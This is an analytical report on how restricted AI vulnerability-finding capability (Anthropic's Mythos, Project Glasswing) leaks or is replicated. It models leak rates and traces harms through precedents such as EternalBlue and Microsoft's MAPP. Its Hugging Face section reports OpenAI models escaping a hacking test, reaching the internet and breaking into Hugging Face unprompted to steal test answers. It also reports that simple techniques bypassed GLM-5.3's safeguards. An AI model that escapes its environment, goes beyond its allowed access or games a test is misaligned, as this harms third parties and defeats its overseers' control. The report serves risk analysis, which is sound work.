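In April, the security company AISLE tested eight openly available models on a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight identified it. This seems to show that attackers had a substitute for Mythos from the start. AISLE cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained the flaw, gave it to each model with some context about where the function's input came from, and asked the model to look for security problems.

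So the models did not have to search for the flaw. An attacker could give every function in an operating system to a cheap model in turn, but then false alarms become the main problem. If a program had 50,000 functions and the model wrongly flagged 2% of them, the attacker would have to check about 1,000 false reports to find perhaps a handful of real flaws.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a harder test with nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models could recognise each flaw when the author pointed them to it and told them what to look for. The author then gave the models the file that contained the flaw, without those hints, and let them read the rest of the program. The best models, including GPT-5.5 and a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, found about four of the nine. Gemma 4 had some extra attempts because the software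 running it kept crashing.

One person ran this experiment, testing most models only once, and calls the data sparse. The models had internet access and could have looked up the flaws, though the author saw no sign that they did. Still, the fall from nine to four is a reasonable first measure of how much help AISLE's models received. Cheap models could probably have found some of what Mythos found in the spring, but would have missed much of it.

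### How often two searchers find the same flaw

An attacker can also replicate a single finding without a model as capable as the one that produced it. For example, a Glasswing member might find a flaw in a hospital's software and keep it secret while the supplier writes a patch. If a gang finds the same flaw independently, secrecy no longer protects the hospital, even though nothing has leaked.

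Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different parties found the same software flaw when people did most of the searching. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection would become public within a year because someone else found them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including browsers and Android. It estimated that at least two parties found 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

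The studies measured different things. RAND's figure came from flaws that skilled attackers had collected for their own use, and it didn't count rediscoveries that stayed secret. The higher figure came from flaws that people had reported, often in programs where many researchers were looking for rewards. Both studies implied that most secret flaws would go at least a year without anyone else finding them.

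AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery, but nobody knows by how much. The effect depends on whether different models search in the same places. If a program has 10,000 flaws and two searchers each find 100 at random, they will have one in common on average. If both draw their 100 from the same 200 easiest flaws, they will share about 50. Models with similar training that search the same popular programs may well behave more like the second pair. This fits the nine-flaw experiment, in which other models found several of Mythos's discoveries within hours of searching. It also fits the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI have separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

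A good measurement would compare the flaws that several models find in the same software before anyone publishes those flaws. Until someone does that, members would be unwise to rely on the 2017 rates when deciding how long a flaw can be left unpatched.

### The warnings of 2026 and what followed

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. Z.ai gave much less warning on 14 August, when it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

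Those safeguards turned out to be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues also concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That was on 29 September, less than four months after Anthropic's forecast and less than six months after Glasswing began.

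Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments regard open-weight models as dangerous, so its word alone is not enough. GLM-5.3 does less well on Barry's index. If the six to seven months are counted back from the model's release in August, it was still less capable than Mythos Preview by that measure. AISI's December result is stronger evidence because it comes from a government institute and concerns Mythos 5, a later model than the Preview. Anyone could download a comparable model five months after Mythos 5 came out.

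The first such models therefore appeared somewhat earlier than forecast. However, the forecast was about many companies, and the clear cases so far are OpenAI and Moonshot AI, with Z.ai a more debatable one.

In October, a run of critical flaws was found in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting product GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) re-examined his earlier views because of it, but his best guess was that defenders had also sped up their patching. One would expect a surge in disclosed flaws if either attackers or defenders had better tools, so the surge alone is not enough to determine how many of the flaws attackers found first, or whether they used open-weight models to find them.

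### Adding the chance of a leak to the chance of replication

Outsiders can get a restricted capability through a leak or by building it themselves, and hazard rates can be used to combine the two risks. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a rate of 1.5 a year, the chance on any one day is about 1.5/365, or 0.4%. A yearly rate can exceed 1 because it is not the probability that the event happens within a year.

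If an event happens at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that it has not happened after t years is e^(−λt). For example, if attackers obtain an equivalent model through replication at a rate of 1.5 per year, the probability that they have one within six months is 1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.5), or 53%.

If leaks also occur at a rate of 0.25 a year, the attackers lack the capability only if neither event has happened. When the two are independent, the probability of this is e^(−1.5t) × e^(−0.25t) = e^(−1.75t), so the rates add. After six months, the probability that attackers have the capability is 58%. Commey uses the same rule to combine theft, distillation, resold access and rival releases into a single rate for each group of outsiders.

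These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured either one. Their value is in showing how much a leak matters at different speeds of replication:

| Replication rate (per year) | Chance attackers have the capability in six months, with no leaks | The same, with leaks at 0.25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% |

If nobody could replicate the capability, all of the risk would come from leaks. At a replication rate of 3 a year, leaks add less than three percentage points to the risk. With the middle figures of 1.5 replications and 0.25 leaks a year, outsiders get the capability after just under 7 months on average, compared with 8 months if there were no leaks, so perfect security would gain about a month.

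An average can understate the advantage attackers gain from an early leak, however. A constant rate of 1.5 implies a 12% chance of replication in the first month, which is too high if a rival has to train a new model to catch up. The true rate probably starts near zero and rises as competitors finish their work. A leak can happen on the first day, as the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview did. If attackers had copied its weights that day, they would have gained nearly five months on those who waited for GLM-5.3, compared with a few weeks at most if they had copied them in August.

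The rule also assumes that a leak does not affect replication. But stolen methods or copied answers could raise the replication rate, and adding the two original rates would then understate the danger.

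## What happens to outsiders when attackers get the capability

When attackers gain a capability like that of Mythos, through a leak or by replication, the harm they can do depends largely on which flaws remain on outsiders' machines. A repair by a member of Project Glasswing can protect millions of people outside the project. But it passes through several parties before it reaches them, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

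### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a bank that belongs to Glasswing uses Mythos to check a file-transfer program, and the hospital runs the same program.

| Step | Who knows about the flaw afterwards | Is the hospital safe from it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank finds the flaw | The bank, and anyone who found it independently | No |
| The bank reports it privately | The program's maintainers as well | No |
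| The maintainers write and test a fix | The same people | No |
| The maintainers publish the fix | Potentially anyone who studies the fix | No, and an attack is now easier to build |
| The hospital installs the fix | The same people | Yes |

The hospital is safe from the flaw only after the last step. The step before it puts the hospital at greater risk for a while, because attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one and work out what was wrong. This used to be slow work for specialists. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of how AI companies should time their releases, cites research showing that the time needed to turn a fix into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Ament and colleagues' $1,000 attacks on Firefox, built with an open-weight model, also started from published fixes.

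Maintainers have to release a fix so that users can install it, but they and whoever found the flaw can withhold the written explanation of it. According to Anthropic, researchers by convention publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. That delay protects users less if a model can reconstruct the explanation from the fix in an afternoon.

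Landolt and colleagues assume that nobody is protected before the fix comes out, and that afterwards a constant share ρ of the affected machines installs it each day. The share still exposed after t days is therefore 1 − ρt, until it reaches zero. If ρ is 2%, full protection takes 50 days. Attackers who need 14 days to build an attack from the fix will find 72% of machines still exposed, while those who need one day will find 98% exposed. Across all the machines, the average exposure to a working attack is about 13 days in the first case and 24 in the second. The faster attackers nearly double the exposure, even though maintainers and users work just as quickly in both cases.

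In practice, many machines update automatically within days, but some never update, so attackers can exploit a flaw for years after a fix is released.

### Who inherits a repair

Firefox users are the clearest example of outsiders who benefit without doing anything. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox normally updates itself, so a nurse who uses it at work received the fixes without having access to the model or knowing about the flaws.

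Customers of online services can have even less to do. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. When Cloudflare repairs one of its own servers, the owners of those websites don't have to install anything.

Other outsiders inherit little or nothing, for different reasons.

**Maintainers of small open-source projects** are often unpaid volunteers, though companies around the world use their software. When Anthropic reports a flaw, they have to check the report, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch.

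Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a data transfer tool that many other programs rely on. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Someone still had to read those 19, so the restricted capability gives a maintainer in this position more work immediately and protection only later, if at all.

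Companies with paid engineers can patch flaws faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers.

**Users of old or custom software** may have nobody to write a fix. A hospital scanner might depend on a version of Windows that Microsoft stopped patching years ago, and a water utility might run a control program from a contractor that has since closed. Glasswing members have little reason to examine such software, but an attacker with an equivalent model has reason to if it controls something worth holding to ransom.

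**Small hospitals and utilities** often have a fix available but lack the staff to test it, or can't easily switch off the machine that needs it. Larger organisations are also slow to patch. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that flaws attackers are known to exploit typically take three months to patch.

In late August more than 100 technology and financial companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reported that the letter urged leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training. The letter is good evidence that the industry recognises the gap, but weaker evidence of what hospitals and utilities want, because many of the signatories sell the products those organisations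 would need.

**Banks and governments** responded quickly in April. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several large American banks then began testing the model. European banks did not get access at first, and in response the French company Mistral AI began developing its own model. If Mistral succeeds, the restriction will have led a company to replicate the capability to defend its customers.

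Some outsiders praised Anthropic for limiting access, including Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. India's finance minister met banks and officials to discuss the new threats, and participants in a meeting hosted by Japan's financial regulator agreed to form a working group. These steps can help institutions prepare, but they do not let a bank use the model to search its own software.

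At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any connection with the government.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic announced in May that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first six weeks of Glasswing. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it reported finding, but there is no figure for how many the partners fixed as a group.

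The published repair rates come from a separate project, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. As of the first results, also from May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

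The best-known estimate comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared Anthropic's total number of findings with its public ledger, which lists findings the company has reported or plans to report. By early September, 10.5% of the 26,153 findings were on the ledger and 0.8% were marked there as fixed. He repeated the comparison in November in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

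| Open-source findings | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 (10.5%) | 7,349 (19.4%) |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 (0.8%) | 217 (0.6%) |
| Patched, by Anthropic's own count | 421 (1.6%) | 629 (1.7%) |

The last two rows disagree because Anthropic publishes two counts. The ledger may lag because it identifies the affected project only after the disclosure window has closed. VulnCheck stressed that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months, while Anthropic's other count rose by 208. Repairs had therefore probably not stalled, though they were still far behind discoveries.

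All the percentages in the table are also shares of candidates, which is a questionable denominator. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers could not have fixed a flaw that nobody had told them about. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 findings across 680 projects by 2 November, and that maintainers had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. The 12% is a better measure of how maintainers are coping than the 1.7%, which is the share of all candidates that had been patched.

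Nobody knows how many of the remaining candidates are real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. Stenberg's experience was much worse, but he was judging reports that hadn't been through this review, and cURL is only one project. The firms count a finding as real even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so maintainers would presumably accept fewer than 94%.

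In September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and attackers can find flaws during that time too. VulnCheck presented the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign of the same problem, but this evidence is weaker. Anthropic defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase mainly reflects double counting.

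### Why the unfixed flaws are worth stealing

By early November, 629 of the 5,087 reported findings had been patched, leaving 4,458 with no known fix. The security firms had also confirmed up to about 4,100 others but had not yet reported them to maintainers, although some of these were duplicates or already known. Anthropic blames the delay on limited capacity.

The public can't learn much about an unfixed flaw from the ledger. For each one, the ledger shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the full record. People can use the hash to check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the record, but they can't reconstruct the record from it. The full record would be far more useful to a thief because it gives the project, the flaw's location in the code, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw.

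Someone who stole a set of these records could skip most of the search and start with flaws that the outside firms had already confirmed. Many would be worthless, because they affect obscure programs or require conditions that rarely occur. But if only one in a hundred of the 4,458 (a guess) were good enough to break into widely used systems, the thief would have about 45 to choose from. The unrepaired flaws that the partners found would add to the total, and may be more valuable, since Anthropic chose partners whose software is important.

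Anthropic can't reduce the number of unrepaired flaws simply by reporting them all at once. Each report gives another person the details of a flaw, and a maintainer who already has a hundred reports won't fix the next flaw any sooner. Holding a report back keeps the details among fewer people, but it also means nobody fixes the flaw in the meantime.

So far attackers have used few of the flaws that became public. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic and found evidence of real attacks on two. This suggests that most of the discoveries are of limited use to criminals, at least once they are public. It is weaker evidence about a stolen list of flaws with no fix, because attackers who use a flaw only they know about don't have to hurry, and their victims may not realise how the attackers got in.

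### EternalBlue

The most damaging precedent for such a theft is that of EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) built to break into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing system. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online for anyone to download.

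WannaCry followed on 12 May, 59 days after the fix. It was ransomware, which locks victims' files so that attackers can demand payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

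English hospitals were among the worst affected. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals and related services. It estimated that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

The second large attack, NotPetya, began on 27 June, more than three months after the fix. It entered companies through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data on the machines it reached. Ukraine was the main target, but the attack also spread to multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. A White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion. Britain and the United States attributed the attack to the Russian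 military.

The fix worked on machines that had it, but many NHS trusts hadn't installed it by May, even though the NHS's digital agency had told them to in March and April. Others had equipment, such as scanners, that ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported for most customers. Microsoft released a free fix for XP only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

NotPetya could infect even computers that had the fix installed, because it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a network of patched ones. It would be wrong to attribute the whole $10 billion to the leaked tool, EternalBlue. It helped NotPetya spread, but the attackers also had other ways of moving through a network and had got in without it.

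Few of the affected organisations had any connection with the NSA. They had benefited from whatever general security its spying provided, but they suffered most of the harm when it lost the tool. Outsiders to Glasswing would be in a similar position if someone stole its findings on unfixed vulnerabilities, except that they would have no fix to install, whereas the hospitals hit in 2017 did.

A stolen list would also differ from EternalBlue, which was a finished, reliable tool for a flaw present on a vast number of computers. Very few entries in Anthropic's records are likely to be as useful. Attackers in 2017 gained a lot from receiving a finished tool a month after the fix, but with today's models they might have built one from the fix before the leak. A leak after the fix therefore probably matters less now than it did then, and slow installation of the fix matters more.

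### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models attacked Hugging Face, an outsider that could not use those models itself. The company hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know which model was responsible.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. The company had been measuring the models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and had reduced their refusals to see the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and, without anyone telling them to, broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

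The models gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. A later investigation found that the only customer-facing data compromised was in five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and another test, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Neither company has publicly estimated the cost of the damage. It was clearly far smaller than WannaCry's, largely because of what the models were looking for. An attacker could have used the same access to plant malicious code in files that other companies download.

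In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Anthropic's tests also reached real systems. A notice dated 30 July on its *Security* page describes three cases in which a Claude model got from a test environment to the internet and accessed other people's systems.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a capability can harm an outsider without leaving its developer's control in the usual sense. The intrusion was not a leak, because no outsider gained the use of OpenAI's models, and keeping members honest and accounts secure would not have prevented it.

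Hugging Face's staff then tried to use hosted AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not tell someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

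Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. David Sacks went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Delangue has an interest in the argument because his business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

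The refusals seem to have delayed Hugging Face somewhat without changing the outcome. It had AI specialists on staff and enough computing power to run a large model. A small hospital would have had neither ready that weekend, and might have had to wait for an outside security firm. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the intrusion.

### Harm traced to leaked Mythos access

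By early December 2026, nobody had publicly traced any attack on an outsider to leaked Mythos access. According to Bloomberg, the people who reportedly began using the model without permission on its launch day had carried out no attacks with it.

The two catalogued flaws that VulnCheck found attackers using do not change this. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Attackers could have learned about it from the public record or found it themselves, and there is no evidence that they got it from a leak. Attacks by AI agents are not evidence of a leak either. According to Forlini, the security company Sysdig reported in July what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, but criminals can also run such agents on public or open-weight models.

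The absence of known harm is more reassuring about stolen accounts than about stolen findings. If someone used a member's account to attack a hospital, Anthropic would probably have a record of the requests that investigators could match to the attack. If someone instead used a flaw from a stolen report, the hospital might discover which flaw let the attacker in, but nothing on its computers would connect that flaw to Mythos.

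## How leak risk and harm change as more members are admitted

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 members in April 2026 to about 200 in June, and Anthropic expects far more organisations to need tools of this kind. Each new member can repair its own software, which may also protect its customers. But each also brings employees, contractors and passwords, and a leak could start with any of them. For a hospital outside the group, a larger membership means more people fixing the software it uses, but also more ways for attackers to get the same capability.

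### Organisations, people, suppliers and time

AI companies usually report how many organisations they have admitted, but the number of people with access can be much larger. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in April David Lindner of Contrast Security thought thousands of people across roughly 40 companies probably had access to Mythos Preview. The programme that replaced Glasswing's invitations in October allows each organisation in its most restricted tier up to 25 approved users, so 200 such organisations could have 5,000 users in total.

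Neither count includes people who work for suppliers. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission included a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where the model was located, using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. Anthropic could have halved the number of Glasswing members without closing either route.

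How long members have access matters as much as how many there are. If each member's yearly risk of leaking stays the same, 50 members with access for four years create as many opportunities for a leak as 200 members with access for one year, because both add up to 200 member-years.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each member leaks the capability at a constant hazard rate of p per year. The chance that one particular member has not leaked it after T years is e^(−pT), by the same rule that applies to replication. If there are n members and their leaks are independent, the chance that none of them has leaked it is e^(−pT) multiplied by itself n times, or e^(−pnT). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

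1 − e^(−pnT)

Nobody has measured p for a restricted AI model. The table uses 0.5% a year as an illustration, so an average member would leak about once in 200 years.

| Members | Chance of a leak within a year | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.8 years |
| 200 | 63% | 8 months |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 25 days |

Even if each member is very unlikely to leak anything, a large enough group will probably have a leak. The chance of at least one leak grows more slowly than the membership, because in a large group some leaks come after another member has already leaked.

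When a group grows, the member-years from each period can be added together. Glasswing had about 50 members for its first eight weeks and about 200 for the next eighteen, until the October change. That makes about 77 member-years, which gives a 32% chance of a leak in that time if the risk is 0.5% per member-year. The true number of member-years is somewhat lower, because Anthropic required the organisations it added in June to meet its security requirements before they got access.

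### Unequal members, shared suppliers and the developer itself

Real members differ in how well they protect their access. The formula still holds, because hazard rates add up and p can stand for the average, but the differences affect which members a developer should worry about. If 190 of 200 members each have a rate of 0.2% and the other ten each have 6.2%, the average is still 0.5% and the chance of a leak within a year is still 63%. Removing those ten members, 5% of the group, would cut that chance by about half, to 32%.

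The average leak risk per member may also change as the group grows. Glasswing's early members included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have large security teams. Later members are likely to include smaller organisations with fewer security staff, although some will also have fewer people using the model.

Members' leaks are not independent if they share a supplier. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance of a leak per year, with 0.3 percentage points coming from its own staff and systems and 0.2 from a supplier. If 200 members all use different suppliers, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 63%. If they all use the same one, the supplier's 0.2 points count only once, and the chance falls to 45%.

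A single break-in at a shared supplier could open 200 accounts at once, which weakens the apparent case for sharing one. Attackers would also try harder to break into a company that served every member. If their efforts raised the supplier's break-in rate from 0.2% to 40% a year, the group's risk would return to 63%.

The developer can also leak the capability, and its own weaknesses do not depend on the number of members. If the developer's rate is 10% a year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with no members, 30% with 50 and 67% with 200. For the model's weights, only the developer's rate matters (including that of any company that runs the model for it), because Glasswing members never hold them. Admitting more members therefore mainly increases the risk of losing accounts and findings, and has little effect on the risk of losing the weights, the only leak that would give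 attackers permanent, unmonitored use of the model.

Assuming a constant rate also leaves out what people learn from a leak. A developer that discovers one can expel the member responsible and tighten its rules for the others. These steps come too late if the first leak has already given an attacker a dangerous capability. But if the first leak does little damage, as with the reported use of Mythos Preview, they can make a later, harmful leak less likely.

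### Was the Mythos leak bound to happen?

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" and that every addition to the group made a leak more likely. Under the formula, each added member does raise the risk, but whether a leak was bound to happen depends on p. For 40 companies to have a 95% chance of a leak within a year, each would need an annual leak rate of about 7.5%.

The reported leak also happened on the day of the announcement. If each company has a 0.5% chance of a leak a year, the chance of a leak from 40 companies on any given day is about 1 in 1,800. So either the companies were far less secure than that or the leak came from somewhere else. The reporting suggests it came from somewhere else, since Anthropic was investigating the environment of one of its own suppliers. The incident is therefore weak evidence for Lindner's point about group size, though the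 point is sound.

It fits better with a comment by Raluca Saceanu, chief executive of the security company SmartTech, quoted in Martin's *Claude Mythos Security Breach*. She also called the leak a matter of time, but argued that the risk changes as soon as a capability exists outside the laboratory, even in a restricted preview. On that view, much of the danger arrives when anyone outside the laboratory first gets access, rather than when the two-hundredth member is admitted.

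Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tested whether enough people could have kept quiet for popular conspiracy theories to be true. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed, counted the people who might have known, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. From this he calculated a minimum yearly chance that any one person would give the secret away. The last column below applies his estimates to 5,000 people with access to a restricted model, using the formula above.

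| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person | Chance that 5,000 people leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 2% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 2% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 71% |

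The FBI figure is about 60 times each of the other two, so the method can support almost any view of Glasswing. If an organisation has 25 users and an overall leak rate of 0.5%, its rate per user is 0.02%, which is close to the FBI figure. If the rate per user matched the PRISM figure instead, the organisation's overall rate would be only 0.01%.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many have stayed hidden, and leaving those out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Hagen also criticises the use of whole institutions' headcounts, which has the opposite effect. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and chose large headcounts to get a low estimate. But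 since nobody knows the size of either error, it is hard to say whether his figures are too high or too low.

People's reasons for leaking also differ. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by giving it away. The people who exposed Grimes's three secrets were reporting what they saw as wrongdoing. A bank employee with access to Mythos lacks that common motive because there is no scandal to report. But the employee could sell what the model finds, as Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits, and we can't estimate from Grimes's cases how often people do that.

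A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's equation applied a group's final size to its whole history. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time, and his main results, which assumed groups of constant size, did not change. The mistake would matter for a group that grows. For Glasswing, the original equation would treat all 200 members as present from April and give a 39% chance of a leak by October instead of 32%.

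The remaining difference is that Grimes's formula uses the probability that somebody talks within a year as the yearly leak rate, which caps the rate at 1 even though a leak rate can be higher. The cap hardly matters for small groups. But for the 411,000 people he thought a faked Moon landing would need, he finds that exposure becomes 95% likely after 3.7 years, whereas the formula used here, 1 − e^(−pnT), gives 1.8 years.

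### Microsoft's early-sharing programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) resembles Glasswing much more closely than any of Grimes's secrets does. Microsoft set it up in 2008, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. Through the program, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can update their antivirus and similar products to block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fixes. An attacker could use the same details to build an exploit.

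The one confirmed leak came in 2012. On 13 March, Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that two days later Microsoft became aware of public code that could crash unpatched machines and appeared to match details Microsoft had given to MAPP members. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised a piece of data he had written himself. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, and had strengthened its controls.

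Even after those repairs, Microsoft suspected in 2021 that at least two other Chinese members had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. MAPP had 81 members at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Weighs Fixes to Code-Sharing Plan After Suspected Leak* (2021). SC Media noted in *The Microsoft Exchange hack* that some of the attack tools resembled code Microsoft had shared with members on 23 February, a week before it released emergency patches.

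In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft told MAPP members about them on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to Cyber Security News. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which is itself a MAPP member, thought somebody in the programme had probably used the information to build the attack.

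The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because other people had known about the flaws since May and attackers could have found them independently. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft investigated a possible leak and said only that there were several working theories.

Microsoft nevertheless restricted the programme that month. It left the membership mostly unchanged but gave some members less information, and later. At least a dozen members were Chinese, and a 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report any flaw they find to the government within 48 hours. Members subject to such laws no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw. They now get a general description six hours before Microsoft publishes the fix, so the 48-hour deadline falls after the fix is public. Other members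 get technical guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a strong record. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* quoted Childs as saying that the earliest notices used to go out two weeks ahead, which left time for a report to reach the government long before customers had a fix.

MAPP's history also gives a rough estimate of p. If the programme had about 81 members throughout 2008 to 2025, it accumulated roughly 1,400 member-years. One confirmed leak gives a rate of 0.07% per member per year. Counting the two companies suspected in 2021 and one more for 2025 raises the rate to 0.3%. For a group of 200, those rates imply a 14% to 44% chance of a leak within a year, compared with 63% at the illustrative 0.5%.

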